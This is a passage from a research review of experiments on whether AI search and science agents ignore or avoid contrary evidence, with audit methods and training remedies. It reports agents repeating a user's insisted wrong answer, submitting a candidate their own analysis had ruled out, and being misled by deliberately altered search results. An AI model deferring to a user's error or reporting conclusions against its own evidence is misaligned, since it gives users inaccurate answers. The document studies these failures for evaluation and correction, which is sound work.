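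A wrong final answer doesn't show whether the agent skipped the minutes or read and ignored them. A right answer doesn't show that the agent used the evidence either, since an agent that remembers Amsel from training may name her while ignoring everything it read. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, show that even reading the whole trajectory doesn't solve the problem, because two agents could produce exactly the same run, whatever that run is, but respond differently once the data change. To find out whether an answer depended on the evidence, an experimenter has to change the evidence, or change something else while keeping the evidence fixed.

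### A wrong answer already in the conversation

In one set of their replays of models' wrong closed-book answers, Pagadala and colleagues gave four open-weight models passages containing the right answer, without search tools. They varied only the mention of the earlier wrong answer. The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with supplying the same passages without mentioning the wrong answer.

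| Model | Assistant had stated the wrong answer flatly | User insisted on the wrong answer | Share of definite answers that repeated the error when the user insisted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron | −16.1 | −32.9 | 49.5% |
| gpt-oss | −2.0 | −12.6 | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.0 | −3.5 | 1.1% |
| Gemma | −1.1 | −2.4 | 0.6% |

Three of the models lost 2 points or less when the conversation contained their own confident error. Nemotron lost far more, apparently because it gave weight to assertions in the conversation. It repeated the error in 7.5 percent of responses when the earlier answer was hedged, 27.5 percent when it was stated flatly, and 49.1 percent when the user insisted. Defence of a stored belief explains this poorly, because the wrong answer had come from Nemotron's own memory in every condition, and the model still got 73 percent of the questions right when that answer was absent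 from the conversation.

gpt-oss lost correct answers mostly by abstaining. When the user insisted, it abstained on 34 of the 468 questions it had answered correctly without the reminder and repeated the error on 19. A refusal to confirm the user's answer counted as an abstention, so some of these abstentions may reflect the evidence quite well.

The supplied passages always contained the right answer but not necessarily every step needed to prove it. In a smaller test on nine questions, Pagadala and colleagues used excerpts that a model had reviewed and judged decisive. None of the 180 responses from five models repeated the earlier wrong answer, which had been hedged in half of the cases.

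Scoring errors can also make a model appear to ignore evidence. In a synthetic test, all 800 of a small model's responses were correct, but the scoring program rejected answers followed by a source marker. The model added that marker more often when the conversation contained a wrong answer, so it scored 154 out of 400 without the wrong answer and 0 out of 400 with it.

### When the agent has to open the page

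Pagadala and colleagues also ran Qwen3.5 and Nemotron as search agents, on 25 and 26 questions respectively. The agents opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the runs, even though a page containing the answer was at the top of the first results. If they were avoiding contradiction, they should have opened decisive sources less often when the conversation contained their own wrong answer. Qwen3.5 opened one in 36 percent of those runs and 40 percent of the others, and Nemotron in 46 and 38 percent. These differences amount to one or two runs and go in opposite directions, so the experiment provides no evidence that the agents were avoiding contradiction.

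Putting the decisive passage directly into the context raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron, compared with a neutral passage from the same collection. Nemotron gained less largely because it failed to stop searching and answer. It gave no readable answer in about half of these runs, but 21 of the 26 answers it did give were correct.

The agents rarely repeated a wrong answer after opening a page that contained the right one. In a larger set of unaided searches with the wrong answer in the conversation, they repeated it in 31 of 200 runs, and had opened such a page in only three of those. They could have seen contrary evidence in previews or other documents, but they probably made most of these errors before reading anything decisive.

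Agents that carry out tasks show a similar weakness. In *From Evidence to Action*, agents completed only 31 to 61 percent of tasks that required them to gather evidence and then take one action, such as issuing a refund. Once they had the required evidence, they usually took the right action. Other experiments found more failures after agents had read the evidence. Three of Xiao and Yu's models lost accuracy mainly after opening the counter-evidence, and the agents in *LiveBrowseComp* used only a quarter to a third of the supporting evidence soon after retrieving it.

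### Unused results in scientific work

The highest reported rates of ignored evidence come from scientific agents. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran three models more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight domains, from simulating molecules to identifying ions in a solution. They analysed 626 of the runs in detail, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label each step as, for example, a hypothesis, a test or a piece of evidence, and to link steps that depended on one another. In 68 percent of runs, the agent obtained a result and proceeded without using it. The agent revised a hypothesis in response to refuting evidence in only 26 percent of runs.

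In one run, an agent trying to identify a compound requested a list of molecules with the right formula. The list had 20 entries, including the correct one, but the agent then guessed structures one at a time without consulting it. Nothing on the list contradicted a belief the agent was defending, so forgetfulness or poor planning is a better explanation than avoidance.

The pattern across tasks also suggests inattention. Agents read evidence and then ignored it in 82 percent of runs on routine workflows, 66 percent on planning tasks, and 60 percent on tasks where they had to form and test hypotheses. If agents ignored results to protect their hypotheses, the rate should have been highest on the hypothesis tasks and lowest on routine workflows.

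A run counts toward the 68 percent figure if the agent leaves even one result unused, so the figure is easy to misread. An agent with an independent 5 percent chance of leaving each result unused would do so at least once in 64 percent of runs with 20 results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rate, at 81 percent, compared with 77 percent for GPT-4o and 35 percent for gpt-oss-120b. But it also made more tool calls, so it had more results to leave unused.

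The labelling method may have inflated the rates further. Every tool output counted as evidence, even routine output such as a directory listing. The labelling model was also instructed to omit uncertain links, and non-uptake is defined as a missing link. Three experts reviewed 25 runs and agreed with 95.7 percent of the labels, but reviewing existing labels is a poor way to find missing links. The 26 percent figure has a different weakness, because a run can't contain a revision in response to refutation if the agent's first hypothesis was right.

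An agent can also use evidence without writing that it has. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* (2026) describes 3,175 runs in which experimenters replaced one important tool output with missing, irrelevant or false content and then let the agent continue with unaltered tools. The agents still reached the right answer in 87.5 percent of the scored runs, and in 54.8 percent they did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. In those runs, some agents probably relied on later results and others on memory, but we can't tell which from what they wrote.

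In some of Ríos-García and colleagues' runs, the agent does seem to be defending a belief. One agent simulated the spectrum of its candidate molecule and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had three. It wrote that this ruled the candidate out, but submitted it anyway on the grounds that simulations can have errors. Unresolved contradictions of this kind appeared in 23 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs, 24 percent of GPT-4o's and 8 percent of gpt-oss-120b's. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents.

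### Failing to see what a result rules out

An agent may also leave evidence unused because it can't work out which hypothesis the evidence favours. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) could test this because they knew the truth about every system their agents studied. Each system was a simulated network of 20 invented genes with one hidden fault. The agents experimented on it, named the fault, and then tried to restore the network to health.

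Gogleva and colleagues calculated which experiments would distinguish the true fault from other faults that fitted the initial symptoms. Where such experiments existed, agents ran at least one in 91 percent of sessions, but they named the right fault in only 30 percent of those sessions. Agents typically ran another 16 experiments after the first informative one, so they hadn't stopped too soon.

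The experimenters then gave seven models complete records of earlier sessions. When the prompt named two candidate faults and listed the predicted result of every experiment under each, the models picked the right one 88 to 100 percent of the time. When the prompt named the candidates but omitted the predictions, accuracy fell to between 51 and 74 percent. The models could find the decisive result in a long record and draw the right conclusion from it, but often couldn't work out what results each fault would have produced.

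A further test gave each model a working hypothesis and one result that contradicted it. The models gave up the hypothesis in 94 to 100 percent of cases. They even gave it up in 5 to 13 of 43 cases where the result was inconclusive. The experimenters supplied these hypotheses, and a model might give up one it had formed itself less readily, but the results don't suggest that models generally keep believing whatever they are told.

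The same difficulty could arise in the Orrin Bay example. Before the agent can treat the minutes as evidence that Verrill was not director, it has to estimate what they would have contained if he had been. If it judges that the committee might have called its office manager "director" whether or not Verrill was director, it will read the minutes without changing its estimate of whether he was.

### Data that contradict what the model knows

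Zhang and Li found stronger evidence that prior knowledge can take the place of data. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about datasets that record gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they removed the evidence for the right answer from one copy of the data and altered another copy so that the evidence supported a different option. In one case, they swapped two genes' readings throughout the file.

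Three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) answered 95 percent of the original questions correctly, and 83 percent correctly when given no data. When the data were reversed, they gave the answer the new data supported in 61 percent of runs and the original answer in 30 percent. Only 41 percent of runs met Zhang and Li's full standard, which required a correct answer on the original data, a changed answer or a warning when the data were missing, and the new answer when the data were reversed.

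Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names in ten questions with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data fell from 87 to 27 percent, close to chance, while accuracy with data stayed above 90 percent. The share of runs in which the agents followed reversed data rose from 58 to 93 percent. The agents could already analyse the data, but they often set the result aside when they recognised the gene. Codes also remove other clues that names provide, so prior knowledge may not explain the whole change. Still, this experiment shows more directly than any other here that a belief can stop an agent from using evidence it has obtained.

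The agents seemed to ignore evidence partly because of the answer format. After the experimenters deleted a gene called PECAM1 from the data file, Opus 5.5 noted that it was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". When the experimenters added an option for insufficient data, the Claude agents chose it in 57 percent of runs where the evidence was missing. The PECAM1 question also asked which marker "was used" to identify certain cells in human tendon. Taken literally, this is a question about what researchers did, and editing the file doesn't change what they did.

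*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) gave agents observations from simulated worlds with slightly altered versions of famous physical laws and asked them to state the law. They identified an altered law of gravity in four of five trials, but an altered law of drag in only one of five. In one drag trial, the agent's own analysis favoured a force that grew with speed to the power of about 1.54, but the agent reported the familiar linear law because it was simpler.

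The difference may be due to how strongly the data contradicted each law. The linear law still predicted unseen drag data within the permitted error, whereas one agent rejected Newtonian gravity because the simulated orbit slowly rotated in a way that law doesn't allow. The study was unfinished, and only two of its 22 graded trials used unaltered laws, so it can't establish how much the familiar laws influenced the agents.

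An agent may also check a claim it was given more carefully than one of its own. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) gave five agents running Claude Opus 4.6 a false claim about the timing of light from two kinds of particle. All five measured the timing and rejected the claim. One then justified its preferred measurement by saying that muons inherently spread their light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although the spread in its own table was 6.73 nanoseconds at the distance where this mattered. The agent had plainly read the table, since it had just used it to reject the false claim. Five agents are too few to estimate how often this happens.

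### When to distrust surprising data

One of Zhang and Li's reversed files assigned the readings for RHO, a gene characteristic of the eye's rod cells, to cone cells. Sonnet 5 found the gene most active in cones, wrote that the column "looks mis-annotated", and gave rods as its answer. This counted as a failure to follow the evidence, even though the agent correctly suspected that the file was wrong.

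Chauhan notes that, by Bayes' rule, evidence should overturn a prior belief only when it favours the alternative by more than the prior odds against it. Suppose an agent is 99 percent sure that the answer is rods, and that a dataset of this kind points to the wrong cell type 5 percent of the time. The prior odds are 99 to 1 for rods, and a dataset pointing to cones is 19 times as likely if the answer is cones as if it is rods. The resulting odds are 99 to 19 for rods, so the agent should still answer rods, with 84 percent confidence. If a second, independent dataset also pointed to cones, the probability of rods would fall to about 22 percent and the agent should switch.

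Zhang and Li object that the agents suspected errors selectively, in the data that contradicted the expected answer. A Bayesian agent would do the same. In this example, the probability that the dataset is wrong starts at 5 percent, rises to 84 percent if the data point to cones, and falls below 0.1 percent if they point to rods. Suspecting mainly surprising results is therefore not enough to show bias. The agent would be at fault if it kept its full confidence, concealed the conflict, or went on dismissing independent results as they accumulated. Most runs that kept the original answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict, but only 13 percent of them claimed that the data fully supported it.

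This defence is only as strong as the agent's grounds for its prior belief. An agent has good reason to be confident about rod cells, which biologists have studied for a long time, but Nemotron had no comparable reason to trust the wrong answers it had produced from memory to difficult search questions.

Agents also often trust tools too much. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, rewrote web search results to support a plausible wrong answer. Agents gave that answer 68.0 percent of the time on average across 14 models, and 56.4 percent of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II after reading the altered results. Four stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, still gave up 33 to 40 percent of their correct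 answers.

Trusting the search results was reasonable. The 14 models answered only 55 percent of these questions correctly from memory, and many questions concerned facts that change over time, so accurate search results would usually have improved their answers. The agents also took some account of plausibility. When the altered answer was unrelated to the question, such as "11" for the name of Germany's chancellor, they adopted it in only 12.6 percent of runs.

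## How to detect selective avoidance

Many agents in these experiments missed or ignored contrary evidence, but most of them could have done so for an ordinary reason, such as a bad query, a tight budget or trust in the user. A test for selective avoidance has to rule those reasons out. The table starts with Golman and colleagues' two conditions for active avoidance. For the avoidance to be selective, the agent must also have reason to think the evidence bears on the answer, and must look less because of which answer it expects the evidence to support.

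| Condition | Control | Rival explanation it removes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent knows the evidence exists | Show the document's title whatever the agent searches for | A poor query or low ranking hid the document |
| The agent can get it at negligible cost | Make opening free, keep documents short and set no deadline | The agent was saving its budget |
| The agent has reason to think it matters | Give the document a plainly relevant title, and ask a copy of the agent whether it could change the answer | The agent overlooked the document or thought it useless |
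| The agent looks less because of the expected direction | Keep the documents fixed and swap which answer the agent favours | Habit, position on the page or a preference for certain sources |

In the Orrin Bay example, the experimenter could return the same results page for every query and list the arts committee's minutes on it. The agent might still fail to notice the minutes' title, so the experimenter could copy the conversation and ask the agent in the copy which documents are available.

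In a stricter test of the cost condition, every page opens by default and the agent must use a tool call to skip one. Golman and colleagues regard giving something up to remain ignorant as clear avoidance, as when people gave up $10 to avoid learning the result of a herpes test.

The last condition requires a document's title to suggest which answer the document supports, while leaving the agent a reason to open it. The experimenter could put two titles on the same minutes, "Arts Committee, June 2011" and "Arts Committee, June 2011: report from I. Amsel". An agent that favours Verrill and avoids contrary evidence should open the minutes less often under the second title. An agent that aims only for accuracy should open them at least as often, because a page that might contradict its answer is more likely to improve it.

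### Why stopping after agreement proves little

An unbiased agent may stop after evidence that agrees with it and keep searching after evidence that doesn't, so this pattern alone doesn't show bias. Suppose an agent is choosing between two names, Verrill and Amsel. It gives Verrill a probability of 0.8, applies the same standard to both names by answering as soon as either reaches 0.9, and runs a check that is 70 percent accurate. If the check favours Verrill, his probability rises to 0.56/0.62, or about 0.903, and the agent stops. If the check favours Amsel, Verrill's probability falls to about 0.63 and the agent continues.

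One remedy is to compare runs in which the agent is equally confident. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.85 to Verrill, its original favourite, in some runs, and 0.85 to Amsel in others, where the evidence has changed its mind. An unbiased agent should be about equally likely to stop searching and answer in both groups. An agent that is protecting its first view should do so more readily in the Verrill group.

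This comparison depends on how the experimenter measures confidence. An agent that gives contrary evidence too little weight will also report too much confidence in Verrill, so matching runs on reported confidence can hide the bias. An experimenter who wrote the documents and knows how reliable they are can calculate the correct probability from what the agent has read. If the agent treats both names alike when reported confidence is equal, but not when the calculated probability is equal, it is probably misjudging the evidence rather than choosing when to stop in order to protect an answer.

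The runs should also have used a similar number of searches. In the example, one result for Verrill is enough to reach 0.9, but Amsel needs five more results than Verrill. By then the search engine may return few new documents. *ITER* (2026) examines 26,482 runs by the search agent Tongyi-DeepResearch, which received ten documents per search. On average, 7.6 of the ten were new at the second search, 6.6 at the third, and 3.9 from the eighth onward. An agent that expects repeats has a good reason to stop searching. It may therefore answer sooner in the Amsel group, which would hide any reluctance to accept Amsel.

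### Swapping the favoured answer

A cleaner remedy is to keep the documents fixed and change which answer the agent favours. Golman and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Brock and Balloun, who played speeches to smokers and non-smokers through static that listeners could clear by repeatedly pressing a button. Smokers were more eager to clear the static from a speech denying that smoking is linked to cancer than from one affirming it, and non-smokers showed the opposite preference. Because the preference reversed between the groups, a difference in the quality of the speeches can't explain it. Smokers and non-smokers also differ in other ways, but an experimenter can avoid this problem with agents by assigning each one a guess at random.

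Let O(d | f) be the share of runs in which the agent opens a document supporting answer *d* while it favours answer *f*, with V for Verrill and A for Amsel. The average preference for agreeing documents is

B = ½ · {[O(V | V) − O(A | V)] + [O(A | A) − O(V | A)]}.

The minutes support Amsel, and the newspaper preview supports Verrill. Suppose an agent trusts official records and opens the minutes in 80 percent of runs and the preview in 60 percent, whichever name it favours. The two brackets are −20 and +20 points, so B is 0. A second agent opens the preview in 75 percent of runs and the minutes in 55 percent when it favours Verrill. When it favours Amsel, it opens the preview in 50 percent and the minutes in 90 percent. Its B is ½ × (20 + 40) = 30 points. This agent also prefers official records, but that preference cancels out.

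If the guess came from the user, a positive B could still reflect deference to the user. The experimenter should repeat the test with a guess from an unnamed third party, and with an answer from the model's own memory. The experimenter can't change which answer the model remembers, but can change the documents. In one version, the minutes support the remembered name and the preview supports its rival. In the other, the names are swapped.

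In Xiao and Yu's keyword search, repeating the guess in a query could change which documents the agent had to choose from. A fixed results page prevents this. To test what the agent chooses to search for, the experimenter could offer two free, ready-made searches, one for records supporting each name.

Varying when an agent receives the user's guess can separate biased searching from biased reading. In another experiment that Golman and colleagues review, Babcock and colleagues gave negotiators the same legal case to read either before or after telling them which side they would represent. Those who knew their side before reading were far more biased. If an agent receives the guess only after it has finished opening documents, the guess can change how it interprets them but not which ones it opened.

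### A hypothetical audit

Suppose an auditor writes 200 questions, each with its own small document collection, and runs an agent on each question twice, once with no guess and once with a wrong guess from the user. Counter-evidence here means documents that support the right answer. For each question *w*, let Z_w be 1 if a given event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Xiao and Yu measure the effect of the guess by the paired difference

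Δ = (1/n) · Σ_w [Z_w(no guess) − Z_w(wrong guess)],

where *n* is the number of questions. The auditor calculates it separately for surfacing counter-evidence, opening it and answering correctly. Because each question is compared with itself, hard questions can't distort the result. The table gives invented counts out of 200 for five imaginary agents, with arrows showing the change from no guess to a wrong guess.

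| Agent | Surfaced counter-evidence | Opened counter-evidence | Answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ash | 160 → 90 | 150 → 84 | 140 → 80 |
| Birch | 160 → 158 | 150 → 80 | 140 → 78 |
| Cedar | 160 → 158 | 150 → 148 | 140 → 90 |
| Elm | 160 → 158 | 150 → 90 | 140 → 138 |
| Fir | 160 → 160 | 150 → 146 | 140 → 138 |

Ash's losses begin at the search stage, so the auditor should check whether Ash's queries repeat the guess and whether it stops searching early. Cedar finds and opens nearly as much counter-evidence as before but uses it badly. Elm opens much less of it and still answers correctly, perhaps because the previews contain enough information. An audit that scored only final answers would miss the change in Elm's behaviour.

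Birch is the best candidate for selective avoidance. Its opening rate falls by 70/200, or 35 percentage points. Suppose it opened counter-evidence only without the guess on 78 questions, only with the guess on 8, and in both runs or neither on the other 114. If the guess made no difference, the 86 questions where the runs differed should split about evenly. The standard error of the difference is

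√(78 + 8 − 70²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.039,

which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 27 to 43 points.

Fir's opening rate falls by only 2 points. If 10 questions changed in one direction and 6 in the other, the 95 percent interval runs from about −2 to +6 points, so the auditor has not detected an effect. This does not show that there is no effect. Xiao and Yu count an effect as negligible only if its 90 percent interval lies entirely within 5 points of zero, and Fir's extends to 5.3 points.

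The auditor still can't conclude that Birch avoids contrary evidence, because Birch may be opening fewer documents of every kind. To check, the auditor puts one document for each answer on a fixed page and removes any penalty for opening them. If Birch now opens the contrary document in 190 of 200 runs, it was probably saving tool calls. If it instead opens the contrary document in 85 runs and the agreeing one in 170, the auditor changes the user's guess to the other answer. If Birch still neglects the same document, the cause is something else about that document, such as its source. If it now neglects the other one, its choice depends on whether a document agrees with the guess. The case for selective avoidance is strong if copies of Birch also recognise that the neglected document could change the answer, and the pattern persists when no user has offered a guess.

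Two ways of excluding runs can mislead the auditor. The first is to count only runs in which the agent opened counter-evidence. After a wrong guess, GPT-5.6 Luna named the wrong author in a smaller share of these runs. This looks like an improvement, but the guess had also removed most runs from the comparison, because the agent did not open counter-evidence in them. The second is to drop runs that returned no answer. Fable 5 returned no answer in many of Xiao and Yu's runs, and depending on what those answers would have been, the wrong guess could have lowered its accuracy by 17 points or raised it by 30.

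### What ordinary logs can show

The operator of a deployed agent rarely knows the right answer to a user's question, but can still compare the evidence with whichever answer the user or agent favours.

The direction of the queries is one such measure. A results page leans towards a guess if more of its documents support the guess than support the rival answer. Xiao and Yu calculate the share of each run's pages that lean this way, then average the shares across runs. A wrong guess raised the average from 40 to 84 percent for Luna but only from 39 to 46 percent for Opus 5. The measure can detect a one-sided search but not its cause.

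An operator can also count contrary results that the agent saw but didn't open. The count means little alone, because agents leave most results on a long page unopened. It is more useful when compared with how often the agent leaves agreeing results unopened at the same position on the page.

The origin of each query's terms shows whether the search responds to what it finds. *LiveBrowseComp* traced this using the agents' reasoning, but a search provider sees only the queries. Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, studied 14.44 million requests that outside agents had sent to DeepResearchGym, a search service for researchers. They defined the context-driven term adoption rate as

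CTAR = (new query terms found in earlier results) / (all new query terms).

If an agent searches for "Orrin Bay festival director" and then for "Orrin Bay arts committee minutes", the new terms are "arts", "committee" and "minutes". If the first results contained "arts" and "committee" but not "minutes", the rate is two thirds, because two of the three new terms had already appeared. Across the logs, the rate averaged 54 percent, or 49 percent when counting only the most recent results.

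A match doesn't prove that the agent took the term from the results, because it could have remembered a word that also appeared there. An agent that paraphrases what it reads gets a low rate even if it read carefully. The rate was only 21 percent for near-duplicate queries, but Ning and colleagues assign 0 to any query that adds no new terms, so exact repeats lower the rate by definition.

CTAR also does not measure direction. An agent that takes every new term from the preview naming Verrill scores 100 percent even if it disregards the minutes. To look for avoidance, an operator could calculate separate rates for terms found only in agreeing documents and terms found only in contrary ones.

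Some patterns are ambiguous however the operator counts them. In fact-finding sessions, near-duplicate queries rose to 43 percent of steps by the ninth step. Ning and colleagues note that this could mean a stalled search or careful verification, and their logs lack prompts, records of what the agents attended to, and any measure of success.

Logs may be most informative as a source of questions for an experiment. An operator can rerun a logged question without the user's guess, then with the opposite guess, and compare which documents the agent opens. This comparison doesn't require a known right answer. It also avoids comparing users who offered guesses with users who didn't, since the two groups probably ask different questions.

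### Model judges and stated reasons

At this scale, a language model usually has to decide which answer each document supports and whether a run looks like avoidance. Its errors matter most when avoidance is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs involve avoidance, and the model correctly classifies 95 percent of the runs with avoidance and 95 percent of those without it. It flags 19 runs correctly and 49 wrongly, so only 28 percent of the flagged runs involve avoidance.

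High agreement between judges can also be misleading. In Tafveez's study, two people labelling the models' reasons for inspecting or skipping evidence agreed 92.2 percent of the time. But almost every reason belonged to the same category, so they would have agreed about 78 percent of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is

κ = (0.922 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.65,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Ning and colleagues found that two language models gave the same label to 95 percent of a sample of 2,000 query pairs, but two models can agree because they make the same mistakes.

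Language models used as judges can score well on constructed test cases and still misgrade real output. All seven judges that Xiao and Yu tested scored at least 96.7 percent on 330 constructed cases, but a later audit found that some grades were based on only the first 2,000 characters of an answer. Regrading the 342 affected answers in the main data changed 35 grades. Xiao and Yu also counted an agent as adopting the wrong candidate if its answer was incorrect and contained that candidate's full name. A check of 155 responses found 20 that met this rule without choosing the candidate. Removing those cases reduced the measured effect of result order on Opus 5 from 26 to 23 points, which did not change the conclusion.

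An agent's own explanation is weaker evidence than its behaviour, as Tafveez's edited scenarios showed. In that study, any explanation that compared costs and benefits was also labelled "expected value", so one that valued ignorance as well would not have counted as strategic ignorance. An auditor can test a stated reason by checking what it predicts. If an agent says it skipped the minutes because they were too long, it should open a shorter version, whichever name they support.

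### Wilful blindness as a check left unrun

A company that uses search agents may later have to explain why it didn't know something that its agents could easily have found. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes measuring how easily a company could have established a fact. Each available procedure gets a score

s = [1 / (1 + T/τ)] · (1 − ε),

where *T* is the expected time or cost of the procedure, τ is a reference value for that cost, and ε is the probability of error. The company's score for the fact is that of its best procedure. If errors in retrieving, generating and verifying information are independent, then

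ε = 1 − (1 − ε_ret)(1 − ε_gen)(1 − ε_ver).

Suppose an agent can check a safety record in 2 seconds without generating any text, with a 1 percent chance of a retrieval error and a 2 percent chance of a verification error. The score is about 0.94 with a reference time of 60 seconds, but about 0.49 with a reference time of 2 seconds. A court would have to settle on a reference time before it could learn much from the score.

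Perrier argues that a company is wilfully blind if it suspects that a fact is likely and deliberately does not run a high-scoring check. In one example, a regulator warns a financial firm about transactions that suggest sanctions evasion. A query could find them in seconds, but a manager tells staff not to run new screens until the next audit. Perrier considers a company reckless if it relies on a procedure despite clear evidence that it is unreliable, and negligent if it fails to build adequate procedures.

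A high score can't establish wilful blindness by itself, because it also supports a finding of constructive knowledge, which covers what a company should have known. The two differ in what the company believed and intended, which the formula doesn't measure. Perrier describes the unrun check as cheap "and/or" reliable, but the score approaches 1 only if the check is both. The score also omits the value of information, so it can be high for a fact that would not change any decision.

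US law sets a demanding standard for wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court required that a defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning it. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had copied an SEB deep fryer, choosing a model sold abroad that carried no US patent markings. It then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents, but did not tell him it was a copy. The court found that this met the standard, but held that "deliberate indifference" to a known risk would not have been enough.

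If an agent didn't open a document, that therefore proves little about the company that runs the agent. The agent may have skipped the document out of habit, and perhaps nobody at the company suspected what it contained. The case against the company would be stronger if managers believed that a product was probably unsafe and told the agent not to search the folder of test results. That instruction would be deliberate, and the agent's logs could contain a record of it.

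## How to correct it

An operator who finds that an agent misses contrary evidence can change its instructions, retrain it, or change the software that runs it. Which change works depends on the step at which the agent fails to find or use the evidence. Having the agent search for opposing documents helps if its queries were one-sided, but may do harm if it already finds those documents and misjudges them.

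### Instructions to look for contrary evidence

Xiao and Yu added one of two sentences to the agent's standing instructions in runs where the user had offered a wrong guess. One told the agent to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis" before answering. The other told it to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, compared with runs with the same wrong guess but no added sentence.

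| Model | Accuracy lost to the guess | Search against: opened counter-evidence | Search against: accuracy | Read both sides: opened counter-evidence | Read both sides: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
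| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Instructing agents to search for evidence against their leading answer recovered nearly all of Sol's loss and about two thirds of Luna's and Qwen3-Next's. These three models had mostly failed to find or open the counter-evidence, and the instruction got them to do so more often. Instructing them to read both sides helped less, probably because that instruction covers only candidates the agent has already seen. If every search result names the author the agent guessed, the agent can comply by opening one of those pages.

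GLM-5 gained 30.1 points, although it opened documents with counter-evidence hardly more often. It was already opening them in most runs, so the instruction must have changed how it used them. The gain is larger than the loss the guess had caused, which suggests that the instruction also corrected some unrelated errors.

With the instruction, MiniMax opened more counter-evidence but became less accurate, so an operator can't judge this remedy by counting opened documents. Even without the instruction, MiniMax tended to name the wrong author after reading a document that supported the right one. Once it favoured the right author, the instruction may have led it to look for reasons to doubt that answer, and every collection held three documents that supplied them.

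### Prompts that change what a model tests

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people solving Wason's number puzzle. The Dual-Goal prompt uses the DAX and MED labels from Tweney and colleagues' version of the puzzle and instructs the model to state a rule for each. A triple that breaks the model's DAX rule then tests its MED rule.

With Think-in-Opposites, the model picks one feature of a known example and tries a triple with the opposite feature. Suppose 12, −36, −36 fits the rule, and the model's hypothesis is that the last two numbers must be equal. It could try 12, −36, −34. If that also fits, equality probably doesn't matter.

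Jhaveri and colleagues report that these prompts raised average success from 42 to 56 percent. Those figures match only the six configurations with visible reasoning, averaged over the two prompts. Across all eleven configurations, success averaged 32 percent with the ordinary prompt, 37 percent with Dual-Goal and 41 percent with Think-in-Opposites. In the five configurations without visible reasoning, Dual-Goal lowered the average from 19 to 13 percent. Success in one of these, Qwen3-32B, fell from 33 to 10 percent, and every rule it got right was a first guess made before any test.

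The prompts can't have helped only by making models run more disconfirming tests. With Think-in-Opposites, QwQ-32B's success rate rose from 50 to 59 percent, while its ratio of incompatible to compatible tests rose only from 0.36 to 0.37. The prompt may also make a model's tests more varied.

A developer may not want to write such a prompt for every task, so Jhaveri and colleagues used distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. The teacher worked through 1,600 practice episodes with the Think-in-Opposites prompt. The student saw the same histories with the ordinary prompt and learned to produce the teacher's reasoning and next test. The researchers kept episodes the teacher had failed to solve, because they wanted to teach testing rather than guessing. On new rules, a model trained on its own prompted outputs did about as well without the prompt as it had with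 the prompt before training.

Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. In the Blicket test, a model places objects on a machine and works out which ones switch it on, and in what combination. Qwen3 students trained on number puzzles did better on this test than untrained models, but worse than untrained models given a Think-in-Opposites prompt for the task.

Jhaveri and colleagues also gave models hard mathematics problems, told them when an answer was wrong, and allowed five more attempts. The trained Qwen3-8B solved 60 percent of one problem set and 40 percent of another, compared with 33 and 30 percent for the untrained model. Qwen3-32B's gains of 7 and 2 percentage points were not statistically significant. Search agents usually aren't told when their answers are wrong, so these results are weak evidence that a trained agent would reopen a question by itself. Practice at long,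 interactive problems may also explain part of the gain, since the comparison was with untrained models.

### Training on altered document collections

Yang and colleagues designed a training method, EchoSpec, for agents that stop searching at the first repeated claim. For each training question, they knew which Wikipedia passage established the answer, and they altered the collection around it in five ways. The table shows these changes for the Orrin Bay question, with the arts committee's minutes as the decisive passage.

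| Change | Example | Right response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase the decisive passage | Reworded copies of the minutes | Amsel |
| Add unsupported true claims | Short pages asserting that Amsel directed | Amsel |
| Add unsupported false claims | The same pages with Verrill's name | Amsel |
| Rewrite the decisive passage | Minutes that name Verrill | Verrill |
| Delete the decisive passage | No minutes, and no related page with the answer | Abstain |

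The true and false claims share their wording, so an agent can't learn to tell them apart by style and has to find the minutes.

The small models rarely searched past the copies, so reinforcement learning would have had little of that behavior to strengthen. Yang and colleagues therefore started with demonstrations. They gave a larger model a note naming the articles that led to the decisive passage, and the model searched for those articles in turn. The researchers kept a run only if the model reached the passage and answered correctly, or abstained after at least three searches when the passage was missing. The model also could not mention the note, or search for a listed article before its title had appeared in the question or an earlier result. The researchers then removed the note from the 3,582 runs that passed and trained the smaller model to imitate them.

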